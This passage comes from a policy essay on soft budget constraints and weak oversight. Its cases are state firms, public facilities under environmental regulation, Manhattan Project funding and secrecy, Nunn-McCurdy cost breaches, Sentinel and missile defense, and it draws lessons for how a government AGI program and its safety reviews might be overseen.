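A program that sells nothing has no original profit to compare with its final profit. The nearest equivalent to original profit is the cost baseline and milestones it started with. Revising them makes the program look healthier, much as subsidies did for Hungarian firms. An auditor could keep measuring the program against the original baseline and milestones, and could check whether teams that met their original targets later received more money than teams that didn't. The program as a whole is only one case, but its research teams might provide dozens.

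The main remedies of the 1990s are less useful for an AGI program. Outside owners imposed discipline because they had their own money at stake, and competition worked because customers could go elsewhere. If the state pays for everything and is the only customer, the program has neither outside owners nor competition. Hard budgets may also do less for research than for manufacturing. Djankov and Murrell report research in which harder budgets led Czech, Hungarian and Polish firms to cut costs but not to find new sources of revenue. Cutting costs would be welcome in an AGI program, but its purpose is to produce something new.

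A government can try to improve state firms without selling them by replacing their managers. In the 1980s the Chinese government kept its firms but often changed their managers. By 1989 only 11 percent of the managers in one sample were still in the jobs they had held in 1980. Some had won their posts at auction and put down a security deposit, part of which they could lose if the firm did badly. New managers raised labor productivity by about 16 percent. In other countries, new managers helped Czech state firms a little and made no difference to large Ukrainian ones.

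A government that can't credibly threaten to close a program may still be able to threaten its director's career. But this could backfire at a safety gate, because a director who will lose the job over a missed date has a strong reason to argue that the system is safe enough. The threat would have to cover safety failures as well as delays.

### When one public body regulates another

State ownership may soften regulation as well as budget constraints. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) tested this by comparing public and private facilities that do the same work under the same American environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, it studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it studied 4,277 water utilities that each served at least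 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89 percent of the utilities.

They expected public facilities to break the rules more often, partly because obeying is politically harder for them. A public utility that needs new equipment has to persuade politicians to find the money, while a private one can usually pass the cost on to its customers. A public body also has less to fear from breaking the rules. A fine takes money from the same public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and nobody can close a town's only water supplier. The regulator knows this, and knows that the public body's political allies may get a penalty overturned.

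| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any Clean Air Act violation in a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
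| Financial penalty after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The differences in violations were modest in absolute terms. For power plants and hospitals, public ownership raised the chance of either kind of air violation by about one percentage point. Most public facilities complied.

The evidence that regulators go easy on public bodies is weaker than the evidence that public bodies break the rules more. Only the difference in financial penalties is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro also count the water result as a sign of leniency because their data cover nearly every utility, not a sample. That seems generous, since chance could still produce a gap of that size.

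The gap in violations between public and private facilities remained after Konisky and Teodoro controlled for each county's poverty rate, income and unemployment, so it probably isn't explained by public facilities serving poorer places that can't afford upgrades. The age of the facilities is harder to rule out. They could separate water systems that first appeared in federal records after 1981 from older ones, a crude measure, but had no measure of age for power plants and hospitals. Older equipment might therefore account for some of the extra air violations.

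The gap was largest for monitoring violations, in which utilities fail to take samples on time or to report the results. Bad luck with the water supply could also cause health violations, but it can't explain these failures, which depend almost entirely on management. The monitoring result is probably the most relevant one for an AGI program, because nobody can judge a safety case without complete and honest test records.

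When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air analysis to every kind of facility that reports to the federal government, the difference in violations was no longer significant, perhaps because the facilities were too varied to compare. An earlier drinking water study by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that its results broadly agree with theirs after allowing for differences in method. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky called the evidence "pretty good" but warned against simplistic conclusions.

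This reasoning doesn't depend on a facility having sales, so it applies fairly directly to a research program. A fine would have even less effect on a federal AGI program, since it would only move money from one government account to another. An AGI safety authority would also have a harder job than a drinking water regulator, which can enforce numerical limits on contaminants. It would have to decide whether an argument was convincing, which leaves more room to give the program the benefit of the doubt.

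But most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, and only 137 of the plants, hospitals and utilities were federal. The study therefore offers little evidence about how a federal regulator would treat a federal program. Konisky and Teodoro recount an older case that is closer. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, wanted to build the Tellico Dam despite the Endangered Species Act. It lost a series of disputes with other agencies and in the courts, but Congress then exempted the dam from the law.

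## The Manhattan Project

During the Second World War, Congress funded the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, though almost none of its members knew what it was. The project cost about $2 billion and remains the usual model for a government AGI program. The U.S.-China Commission invoked it in 2024, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called for a "Manhattan Project 2," according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project 2 is launched*. Because the project succeeded, it doesn't show how the government would have treated a failure. But wartime papers show fairly clearly who could have stopped the work and how little most of them knew about it.

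### An estimate that grew fivefold

In October 1941, President Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush could not go on to production without the president's further approval. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that in December Bush put the cost of the next stage, including pilot plants, at four or five million dollars.

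Fear of a rival soon added pressure to proceed. In March 1942, Bush wrote in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* that the country might be in a race, but that he had no indication of the enemy's progress and had taken no definite steps to find out. Roosevelt (1942) answered in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* that time was "very much of the essence." The only condition he set for handing the work to the War Department was absolute secrecy.

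Roosevelt approved full-scale production that June. In December Bush's committee put the cost of the whole program at about $400 million, but warned that nobody could yet estimate it even approximately (*Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, 1942, National Security Archive). Physicists had raised their estimate of the material needed for an efficient bomb from between 5 and 10 kilograms to about 25, and the four production methods had not been narrowed to one or two as hoped. The committee also wanted the army's Chief of Engineers to sign contracts for more money than he had, with Congress supplying another $315 million in 1943. Congress sometimes grants this kind of contract authority, but the committee asked the president for it.

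By March 31, 1945, the project had spent $1.493 billion. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), the general in charge expected the total to reach $2.842 billion by mid-1946 if the war lasted that long. The expected date of the first bomb had slipped from early 1944 to August 1945.

Delays did the program little harm. Bush's committee thought Germany might be as much as a year ahead, so it took some comfort in any technical obstacle that both countries would have to overcome, because a longer race gave the United States time to catch up. By that reasoning, a missed milestone hardly counts against a program.

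Reviewers could still turn down particular methods. The project cut centrifuges back to limited research. In November 1942 a committee of industrial engineers judged that separating uranium with magnets was impractical at the method's capacity at the time, and recommended only a $10 million pilot plant. The project later built a large magnetic plant anyway, which a stricter funder might not have allowed, and by April 1945 had used it to bring uranium to the required purity.

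### What Congress knew

The project's money came from two broad army budget lines, one for the engineers and one called "Expediting Production." By 1944 the War Department needed more than it could quietly take from them. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Bush went to the leaders of Congress, bringing General George Marshall to the House meeting. Groves lists four senators and three House leaders whom Roosevelt allowed the department to inform of the project's general purpose. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson describes how $800 million was put under "expediting production." Officials asked the leaders to discourage questions. Edmondson went through the floor debates and found no one who had asked about the item.

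Other members of Congress noticed that something was going on, because the project employed 120,000 people and constituents passed on rumors of waste. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) describes a program that kept investigating leaks and set the pattern for later secret budgets.

*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), by Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson, is the best account of how officials handled Congress. When Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending decided to visit the plutonium site in Washington State, the War Department refused. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, demanded a visit in 1944, and Patterson talked him out of it. In February 1945 Patterson asked another House subcommittee to let the department move more money into "expediting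 production." He told its members that the project had spent $1.2 billion but declined to answer several other questions, and they did not object.

Engel then threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson met him and two colleagues and told them that he did not know what the project was, but that Bush and the country's most capable companies backed it. Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for a while. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves recalled spending most of an afternoon with Stimson on the reply to one of Engel's threats. Engel eventually toured Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, with a few other congressmen. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money, though Edmondson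 advises some caution about Groves's stories.

Engel had influence because a speech on the House floor would have exposed the secret project. But the figures Patterson offered him covered roads and houses, and he could not have judged from them whether the bomb would work.

### The Byrnes memorandum

On March 3, 1945, a week after Patterson's meeting with Engel, James Byrnes sent Roosevelt a memorandum about the project. Byrnes, a former senator, directed the Office of War Mobilization. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he had helped the project get money, materials and top priority. He now warned that spending was approaching $2 billion with no definite assurance of a result. Congressional committees had cooperated so far, he wrote, but the project would face a relentless investigation if it failed.

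Byrnes recommended that a small group of outside scientists review the project, because even eminent scientists might carry on rather than admit failure. He also raised the possibility of continuing on a smaller scale. In his diary, Stimson called Byrnes's memorandum jittery and rather silly. On March 15 he answered it by giving Roosevelt a list of the scientists working on the project, including four Nobel laureates. Like Patterson with Engel, he offered the reputations of the people involved instead of a review.

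Byrnes later made an argument closer to sunk cost, if the physicist Leo Szilard remembered it correctly. When Szilard visited him in May 1945 to urge caution about using the bomb, Byrnes reportedly asked how the government could get money for atomic research from Congress if it had nothing to show for what it had already spent. That argument favored using the bomb, or at least demonstrating it.

There is less evidence that the money influenced the two presidents. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed in September 1944, before Byrnes wrote, that they might use the bomb against Japan after "mature consideration." Truman became president when Roosevelt died. At his first full briefing, on April 25, 1945, he "did not show any concern over the amount of funds being spent," as Groves noted with relief. Wellerstein points out in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that the whole meeting lasted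 no more than 45 minutes.

Completing the bomb also made financial sense for a funder that ignored past spending, like the one in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. At the end of March the project needed about $460 million more to get through June, and Groves expected the first bomb around August 1. Anyone who thought the bomb might shorten the war would have paid that, whether the project had already spent $1.5 billion or nothing. So past spending probably did a lot to secure completion, by making the remaining cost small. The evidence that past spending led to the bomb's use is mostly Szilard's recollection.

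### After the German threat

The project's first justification was that Germany might get a bomb. Yet by late 1942 the Germans thought an attempt to build one would probably fail, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) said that British atomic scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get one, but that the Americans did not accept this. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the American intelligence mission Alsos, found German research papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time.

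Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left on these grounds and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The security chief made him promise not to tell anyone why he was going, so his departure could not start a discussion among his colleagues. Four decades later, in *Rotblat Account*, he tried to explain why others had stayed. Many were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

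Germany's surrender in May 1945 did not stop the work. In his April memorandum, Groves had told Truman that Germany could no longer use an atomic bomb in the war and that Japan had no prospect of building one. He did not ask Truman to decide whether to continue, and wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan." The historian Alex Wellerstein, on the blog Restricted Data, describes the choice of target as less settled. Bush and Roosevelt talked briefly about Japan in June 1943, and Bush tried to explain that the program's emphasis would change if Japan were the target. Much later, Groves recalled that Roosevelt had asked in December 1944 about using the bomb on Germany.

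The United States was still fighting a costly war with Japan, so a government with a perfectly hard budget constraint might also have continued. But the project had other justifications. Bush's committee had argued in 1942 that even if the war ended first, the United States had to be among the nations with atomic power. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Because the program had several possible rivals, it could still be justified when one of them was no longer a threat.

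### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set the air on fire. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy they released might heat more air and spread the reaction around the world. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago part of the project, later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

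Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, examined the idea and found it extremely unlikely. In the 1991 interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said that further calculations by Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos settled the matter. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but in a separate post on Restricted Data, Wellerstein says he has seen only a reference to it. The surviving paper, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb. Its reasoning is probably similar to what the physicists relied on before the test, but Wellerstein is not certain it is the same.

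The paper compares how fast burning nitrogen would produce energy with how fast the hot air would lose it as radiation. The fire can spread only if production exceeds loss. Even when the three physicists assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than anyone expected, the losses were always larger. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, to a factor of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. But heating enough air to that temperature would require completely fissioning at least a thousand tons of material, and the Trinity bomb contained about 13.5 pounds of plutonium.

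The paper still concluded that further work was "highly desirable," because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Teller told a colleague in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller exaggerated the earlier doubt to make a hydrogen bomb sound safe. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled out a spreading nuclear fire in the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances.

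A much-quoted probability comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton. In Buck's telling, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this in 1976, writing that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was impossible. The 1946 paper gives a ratio of energies and no probability, which supports Bethe on the first point. Compton may have been describing the risk he would have accepted, and Buck may have turned it into a result. Either way, the main danger before Trinity was that the physicists had made a mistake, which their own calculation could not rule out.

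Probably no one outside the project could have refused the test on these grounds. Anders (1988) reviewed the published histories for the Energy Department in *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, and they did not show that the question of approving Trinity had reached either president. In his April memorandum, Groves told Truman to expect a test in early July, but his description of the weapon did not mention ignition. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, objected in early 1946 that an underwater test might ignite the sea, and found the case for running "even the slightest risk" exceedingly weak. Trinity had already taken place by then, and Wellerstein found no clear sign that Bridgman's letter changed anything.

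Senior officials did hear of another hazard. In 1942, Bush's committee told the vice president, Stimson and Marshall that the plutonium process carried a very slight chance of destroying all life over a large area. It proposed that the government take on the contractor's liability and said the plant might need an isolated site. The project built it in a remote part of Washington State, so the hazard changed the location and the contract but did not delay the program.

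### How far the comparison goes

Secrecy did the most to weaken control over funding. Congress kept its legal power to refuse money, but the seven members who roughly knew the project's purpose could not judge whether the spending was reasonable, and the rest did not know about the spending. Rivalry mattered more for milestones, because being late in a race was a reason to spend more. Whether safety concerns could have stopped the project is harder to assess. Compton's account suggests that some insiders would have stopped if the danger were large enough, even with Germany possibly ahead. The calculation did not show such a danger, so nobody had to find out whether Groves and Stimson would have let them stop.

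The government could not hide an AGI program as completely as it hid the Manhattan Project. Members of Congress can use commercial AI systems themselves, so they would understand roughly what they were paying for. A secret program could still withhold its test results, which matter more to a safety reviewer than knowing that the program exists.

An AGI program's other differences from the bomb project are mostly unfavorable. A test in the desert proved that the bomb worked, but officials could argue for years over whether a system counted as AGI. Allied troops reached Germany's laboratories and could read the papers there, but American officials are unlikely to get such a look at a Chinese AI program in peacetime. The physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had one well-defined question and a good understanding of the forces involved. Nobody has a comparable theory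 of how an AGI would behave, so a small group of insiders working in secret would be much less likely to get the answer right.

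## American weapons programs: cost limits and test requirements

Congress learns much more about weapons programs today than it learned about the atomic bomb. Since 1982, the Nunn-McCurdy law has required the Department of Defense to notify Congress when the unit cost of a major program rises past set limits. Since 2009, it has also required the department to end a program whose overrun is large enough, unless the defense secretary certifies that the program should continue. Few American laws come closer to refusing an overrun in advance, so its record is good evidence of what such a rule can do to programs that officials consider essential.

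### How Nunn-McCurdy works

The law measures unit cost in two ways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*. The first measure is the total cost of development, procurement and construction divided by the number of units. The second divides only procurement cost by the number of units. Suppose the Air Force spends $2 billion developing an aircraft and then buys 100 of them for $80 million each. The first measure is $100 million and the second is $80 million. If development costs twice as much as planned, the first measure rises by 20 percent and the second doesn't change.

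A program is in breach when either measure reaches one of these thresholds:

| Unit cost growth measured from | Significant breach | Critical breach |
|---|---|---|
| Current baseline | 15% | 25% |
| Original baseline | 30% | 50% |

The original baseline is normally the estimate made just before full development began, and the current baseline is the latest approved revision. Until 2006 only the current baseline counted, so the department could avoid a breach by adopting a new one. Suppose a unit cost rises from $100 million to $124 million, the department makes $124 million the new baseline, and the cost then rises to $153 million. Each increase is below 25 percent, but together they raise the cost by 53 percent.

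Congress added the original baseline as a second benchmark to stop this. The change immediately put 11 more programs in significant breach, an indication of how much growth the revisions had hidden. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) found that 13 of the 17 breaches reported for 2005, the first year under the new rule, were breaches of the original baseline. The department can now revise that baseline only after a critical breach, so it can still erase an overrun, but only a very large one that Congress has already heard about.

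After a significant breach, the department only has to report it. After a critical breach, the secretary must find the cause and estimate the cost of finishing the program as planned, finishing a reduced version, or using an alternative. The secretary must then terminate the program or certify five findings to Congress within a 60-day period. PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold* reproduces the current text, under which the secretary must find that:

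- continuing the program is essential to national security;
- no alternative would provide acceptable capability at less cost;
- the department's director of cost assessment considers the new estimates reasonable;
- the program is a higher priority than the programs that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers are able to control its costs.

A secretary can't quietly keep the program going by doing nothing. According to PolicyRisk's *Breach of Significant Cost Growth Threshold or Critical Cost Growth Threshold*, the department may not commit money to the program's major contracts until Congress has received the certification and a cost report, and a further 30 days of its session have passed. A secretary who certifies the program must also restructure it and withdraw its latest milestone approval, under the section of the code that follows in GovInfo's official edition. The program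 then needs a new approval before it can sign new contracts, although the official who grants approvals can allow contracts that the restructuring requires.

All five findings concern the future, so a program that nobody should have started will pass if it has become worth finishing, as in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. Managers could expect a rescue even if every certification were honest. The secretary who makes the findings also runs the department that chose the program, and the director of cost assessment works for the secretary. The secretary can certify a program without Congress's consent, though Congress can cut the program's money afterward.

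### What the 2026 defense act changed

The defense act for fiscal year 2026 reduced the number of programs the law covers by raising the spending thresholds. A program now generally qualifies if the department expects to spend more than $1 billion on its research or $4.5 billion on its procurement, in 2024 dollars, according to PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) puts the old thresholds at about $525 million and $3.065 billion in 2020 dollars, so the increases go well beyond inflation.

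The act also exempted software programs and some hardware that the department buys by the same route. Highly sensitive classified programs and fast-track prototype programs were already exempt. A military AGI program could plausibly claim all three exemptions.

Even if the law covered an AGI program, unit cost would be an awkward measure, because the program might produce only one system, or many copies at almost no cost. The rules Congress adopted in 2010 for intelligence programs (also published by GovInfo) would suit it better, because they apply to growth in a program's total acquisition cost. They are modeled on Nunn-McCurdy and include a presumption of termination.

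Two smaller changes affect certification. The secretary no longer has to consult the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, after a critical breach. A cheaper alternative no longer has to meet the "joint military requirement," only to provide acceptable capability. The second change makes certification harder in principle, because a program's supporters can't use a demanding official requirement to rule out the alternatives, but the secretary decides what capability is acceptable.

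Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) is the Senate's bill for fiscal year 2027, which the Armed Services Committee reported in June 2026. Its table of contents includes a section on an alternative path through test and evaluation for designated programs.

### How often a critical breach ends a program

GAO counted 74 breaches in 47 programs between 1997 and 2009, 39 of them critical. The Congressional Research Service counted 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015. Counting the overlapping years once gives roughly 53 critical breaches from 1997 to 2015. The Congressional Research Service names four programs that the department cancelled after a critical breach: a Navy missile defense system in 2001, a reconnaissance helicopter in 2008, a presidential helicopter, and a set of radios for vehicles. That is about one cancellation for every 13 critical breaches.

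The presumption of termination doesn't seem to have raised the cancellation rate much. Only two of the four cancellations came after Congress added it in 2009, and the department had 20 critical breaches between 2009 and 2015. The numbers are too small for a firm comparison.

Programs can also end without a formal refusal to certify. GAO identified two programs that the department had declined to recertify and five more that it had terminated for reasons that may have included a breach. Breaches therefore contributed to the end of between 2 and 7 of the 47 programs, or 4 to 15 percent. A manager whose program breached could reasonably expect it to survive.

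A second breach did little to change the odds that the department would refuse to recertify a program. Eighteen of the 47 programs breached more than once, and a missile-warning satellite program called Space Based Infrared System High did so four times. The department refused to recertify only one of those 18, the reconnaissance helicopter.

One reason is that the warning often comes late. Senator John Tower made this point in the original debate in 1981, when he compared the reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks." GAO found that nearly 40 percent of breaches came after the department had decided to begin production, and in the later Congressional Research Service figures it was 20 out of 37. By then the department has paid for most of the development, and finishing looks cheap compared with starting again. Up to 255 days, or 285 in some cases,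 can also pass between a manager's first good reason to suspect a critical breach and the secretary's certification.

However, the Defense Department averaged 2.4 breaches a year in the decade from 2012, down from about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law may have led managers to plan more carefully because they feared termination. The decline could also reflect tighter budgets, fewer new programs, better estimates or unusually stable leadership in the Pentagon's acquisition office, and in 2016 few analysts credited Nunn-McCurdy itself. Some expensive projects may also have moved to the exempt fast track, where an overrun doesn't count as a breach.

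The law can also miss overruns in programs that it covers. Procurement costs for the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers grew by 22.9 and 24.0 percent, but the program never breached the law's limits because the department averaged those ships' costs with those of later ships. When GAO applied the 30 and 50 percent thresholds to research and development costs alone, it found 13 programs that would have breached under this test but hadn't under the law, nine of them critically. Research would be most of an AGI program's cost, so a limit on research spending would be more useful than a limit on unit cost.

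### Sentinel

The Sentinel missile is the most expensive recent test of the law. The Air Force wants it to replace the Minuteman III, which has served as the land-based part of the American nuclear force since the 1970s. Northrop Grumman leads the program. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* that the switch involves replacing more than 600 facilities across five states.

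In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the unit cost had risen by at least 37 percent, which was already a critical breach. By the end of the review that July, the department put the total cost at about $141 billion, up 81 percent from the 2020 estimate of about $78 billion. *Amend Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, cites this increase and criticizes the law as reactive. Most of the growth came from the silos, launch centers and communications, not from the missile.

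The department certified the program anyway. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, said that officials understood both the size of the costs and the risks of not modernizing the nuclear force. They judged that no cheaper alternative would meet the military's requirements. LaPlante withdrew Milestone B approval, the permission to enter full engineering development, and ordered the Air Force to restructure the program.

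More than two years later, the Sentinel program still had no new approval. In February 2026 the Air Force expected a decision by the end of the year and the first missiles in service in the early 2030s (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). The missiles were originally planned for 2029. The new cost figures were still not ready when Air Force leaders described design changes in Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. On December 5, Wolfe (2026) reported in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that approval was close.

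Work continued in the meantime. *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in September the Air Force finished stacking an inert missile upright at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, and that it planned the first flight tests for 2027. So for about 29 months the department withheld milestone approval from Sentinel but kept funding it. The refusal gave engineers time to reconsider the part of the design that had caused most of the overrun, but it probably didn't make anyone at Northrop Grumman doubt that the program would continue.

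Sentinel's delays may have strengthened the case for it. Scanlon reported GAO's concern about the risks of keeping the Minuteman III in service longer. Each year Sentinel slips, the existing missiles age and the need for a replacement becomes more urgent. A late AGI program could benefit in the same way if the government had let other options lapse while waiting for it, for example by moving the best researchers out of private laboratories.

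The critical breach also allows the department to replace Sentinel's original baseline. Later reports can then measure cost growth from a figure near the new estimate, so a program that costs 81 percent more than planned could appear to be on budget.

### Missile defense: into service before the tests

The military normally has to show in tests that a weapon works before buying it in quantity. The government relaxed this requirement for the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which fires interceptors from silos in Alaska and California to destroy long-range missiles in space. Each interceptor carries a "kill vehicle" that separates from its booster and steers into the incoming warhead.

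As early as 1998, an official panel led by Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, reviewed the flight-test plans for several missile defense programs. It warned the government that compressed schedules and too little ground testing had produced a "rush to failure."

In January 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld created the Missile Defense Agency and freed it from the department's usual process for setting requirements and buying weapons. On December 17, 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the first interceptors into service by 2004. Six days earlier a test had failed because the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster. The program had hit its target in five of eight attempts since 1999, all using prototype equipment under conditions the testers had largely arranged in advance.

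The Missile Defense Agency placed its first interceptor in an Alaskan silo in July 2004, before that model had hit a target. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to leave its silo. Congress's auditors reported in 2005 that the system's performance was still uncertain because the agency had not completed a full test with the equipment it was deploying. The agency first hit a target with that equipment in September 2006.

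From then until December 2023, the program hit its target in 7 of 10 attempts, leaving out a 2007 test in which the target malfunctioned. Counting the two failed launches, it hit its target in 7 of 12 attempts after the president's order, compared with 5 of 8 before it. The later tests were generally more realistic, so the system may have improved somewhat despite the similar hit rates. But 20 attempts in 24 years are too few to predict how it would perform in a war.

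The agency repeated the mistake with an improved kill vehicle, which it began to deploy in 2008. The new version missed in its first two intercept tests, both in 2010, and did not hit a target until June 2014. By 2012 the auditors found that the cost of demonstrating that it worked had grown from $236 million to about $1 billion, because the agency had to investigate the failures, redesign parts and test again. Interceptors already in their silos also needed repairs.

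The United States had no other defense against a long-range North Korean missile, so supporters of early deployment argued that an unreliable interceptor might be better than none and that the agency could keep testing and improving the system. This makes sense for a weapon that does little harm when it misses, although a president who overestimated the system might take greater risks in a crisis. The argument is much weaker for an AI system that could cause damage just by operating, because deploying first and fixing the faults later would expose people to the danger that the tests were meant to find.

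Bush's order set a date for deployment and did not make deployment depend on a test result. Once interceptors were in the ground, the agency had met its most visible goal, and a failed test became a reason to spend more on the next one. The usual check on costs was also missing. GAO noted in 2011 that the agency's programs did not report Nunn-McCurdy breaches. It had recommended in 2010 that the agency set cost baselines, which are needed to measure overruns, and tell Congress when it departed from them.

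The department did eventually refuse to continue part of the program. After the test failures, the agency began work on a Redesigned Kill Vehicle meant to be simpler and more reliable. In August 2019, before the new vehicle had flown an intercept test, the department cancelled it over design problems that officials considered too serious to fix at a reasonable cost. The department had already spent about $1.2 billion, and a funder with a completely soft budget constraint would be unlikely to give up such a large investment at that stage.

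But the cancellation did not threaten missile defense as a whole. The department kept the existing interceptors and started a competition for an entirely new one. An AGI program might likewise be able to reject particular models or training methods, as the Manhattan Project cut back its work on centrifuges. It is harder to give up the goal of building AGI, which a serious safety problem might require.

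### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the whole United States that would include interceptors in orbit, raises the same questions on a larger scale. In May 2025 Trump said it would cost about $175 billion and be finished in about three years. That month the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, depending on its size and on launch prices. The estimates covered different things, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they show how hard it would be to say what counts as an overrun before the department has fixed a design.

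Like the earlier program, Golden Dome began with a deadline from the president and has a manager who reports directly to the deputy secretary of defense, outside the normal chain for buying weapons. A short chain of command can speed up decisions, but it also leaves fewer people who could object that a component isn't ready.

Congress could tighten its control of Golden Dome's funding. The administration asked for $9.4 billion of the program's fiscal year 2027 funding as one-time mandatory spending, outside the regular annual appropriations. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* describes a bill that would instead provide the money as discretionary funds, which Congress would vote on every year and could refuse. But the summary justifies moving such requests into the regular budget as a way to provide "stable, sustainable, and predictable funding," and managers who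 can count on stable funding may feel less pressure to meet the program's targets. Whether the annual vote hardens the program's budget constraint depends on what Congress asks to see before it votes.

### Telling sound continuation from softness

The low cancellation rate under Nunn-McCurdy doesn't prove that the Pentagon's budget constraints are soft. McCurdy said the aim was to make senior officials consider whether a program was worth continuing at its new cost. If they consider this properly and usually decide to continue, the law is doing what he wanted. The country may need the weapon, and cancelling it could mean paying for a replacement that would also run over budget.

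A program can breach its unit-cost limit even when its total cost falls. The Army cut its order for Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from 30,000 to 6,264 because it decided it needed fewer. Total cost fell by 36 percent, but unit cost rose by nearly 200 percent, a critical breach, because each remaining shell had to carry a larger share of the development cost. Cancelling Excalibur for this would have punished the Army for saving money. The defense act for fiscal year 2012 let programs like this keep their milestone approval, as long as the cut was not a response to rising costs, delays or technical problems.

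That proviso is needed because managers can use a smaller order as an excuse. The Navy attributed the DDG-1000 destroyer's critical breach to a cut from ten ships to three. The department's analysis found that the program had also tried to combine ten new technologies, four of which were immature when it began. The Army blamed the breach of an Apache helicopter upgrade on a decision to add 56 new aircraft, but the department's cost office estimated that the program would have had a critical breach without them. In both cases an analyst outside the program caught the problem, which suggests that the law's requirement to find the cause is valuable even when the program continues.

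A sound decision to continue a program and a soft one can look the same on the day of the certification, so the better evidence comes from before and after it. If officials revise their cost estimates honestly, programs should come in below the new estimates about as often as above them. Repeated large overruns would suggest that officials chose numbers that made continuation look reasonable. The 18 programs with more than one breach are some evidence of this, but they are not conclusive, because the breach count leaves out programs that came in under their new estimates.

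Behavior at the start of a program is probably more revealing, because a soft budget constraint works through what managers expect. A contractor who feared cancellation would have a reason to give a realistic first estimate. GAO reported in 2008 that the department often underestimated development costs at the outset, by 30 to 40 percent in some cases. The initial estimate for one Army communications network was at least $1.3 billion too low. In 2006 Gary Payton, an Air Force official in charge of space programs, said that a low estimate leads to a low budget, companies bid below the budget, and the real cost emerges five to ten years later. Optimism and ignorance can also cause low estimates, so the pattern is consistent with soft budgets but doesn't prove them. The evidence would be stronger if estimates were worse for programs that everyone considered impossible to cancel.

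According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2017 RAND study found that Air Force programs with extreme cost growth had typically received Milestone B approval too early. If so, a reviewer who approves a program too early helps cause the overrun that another official later has to forgive.

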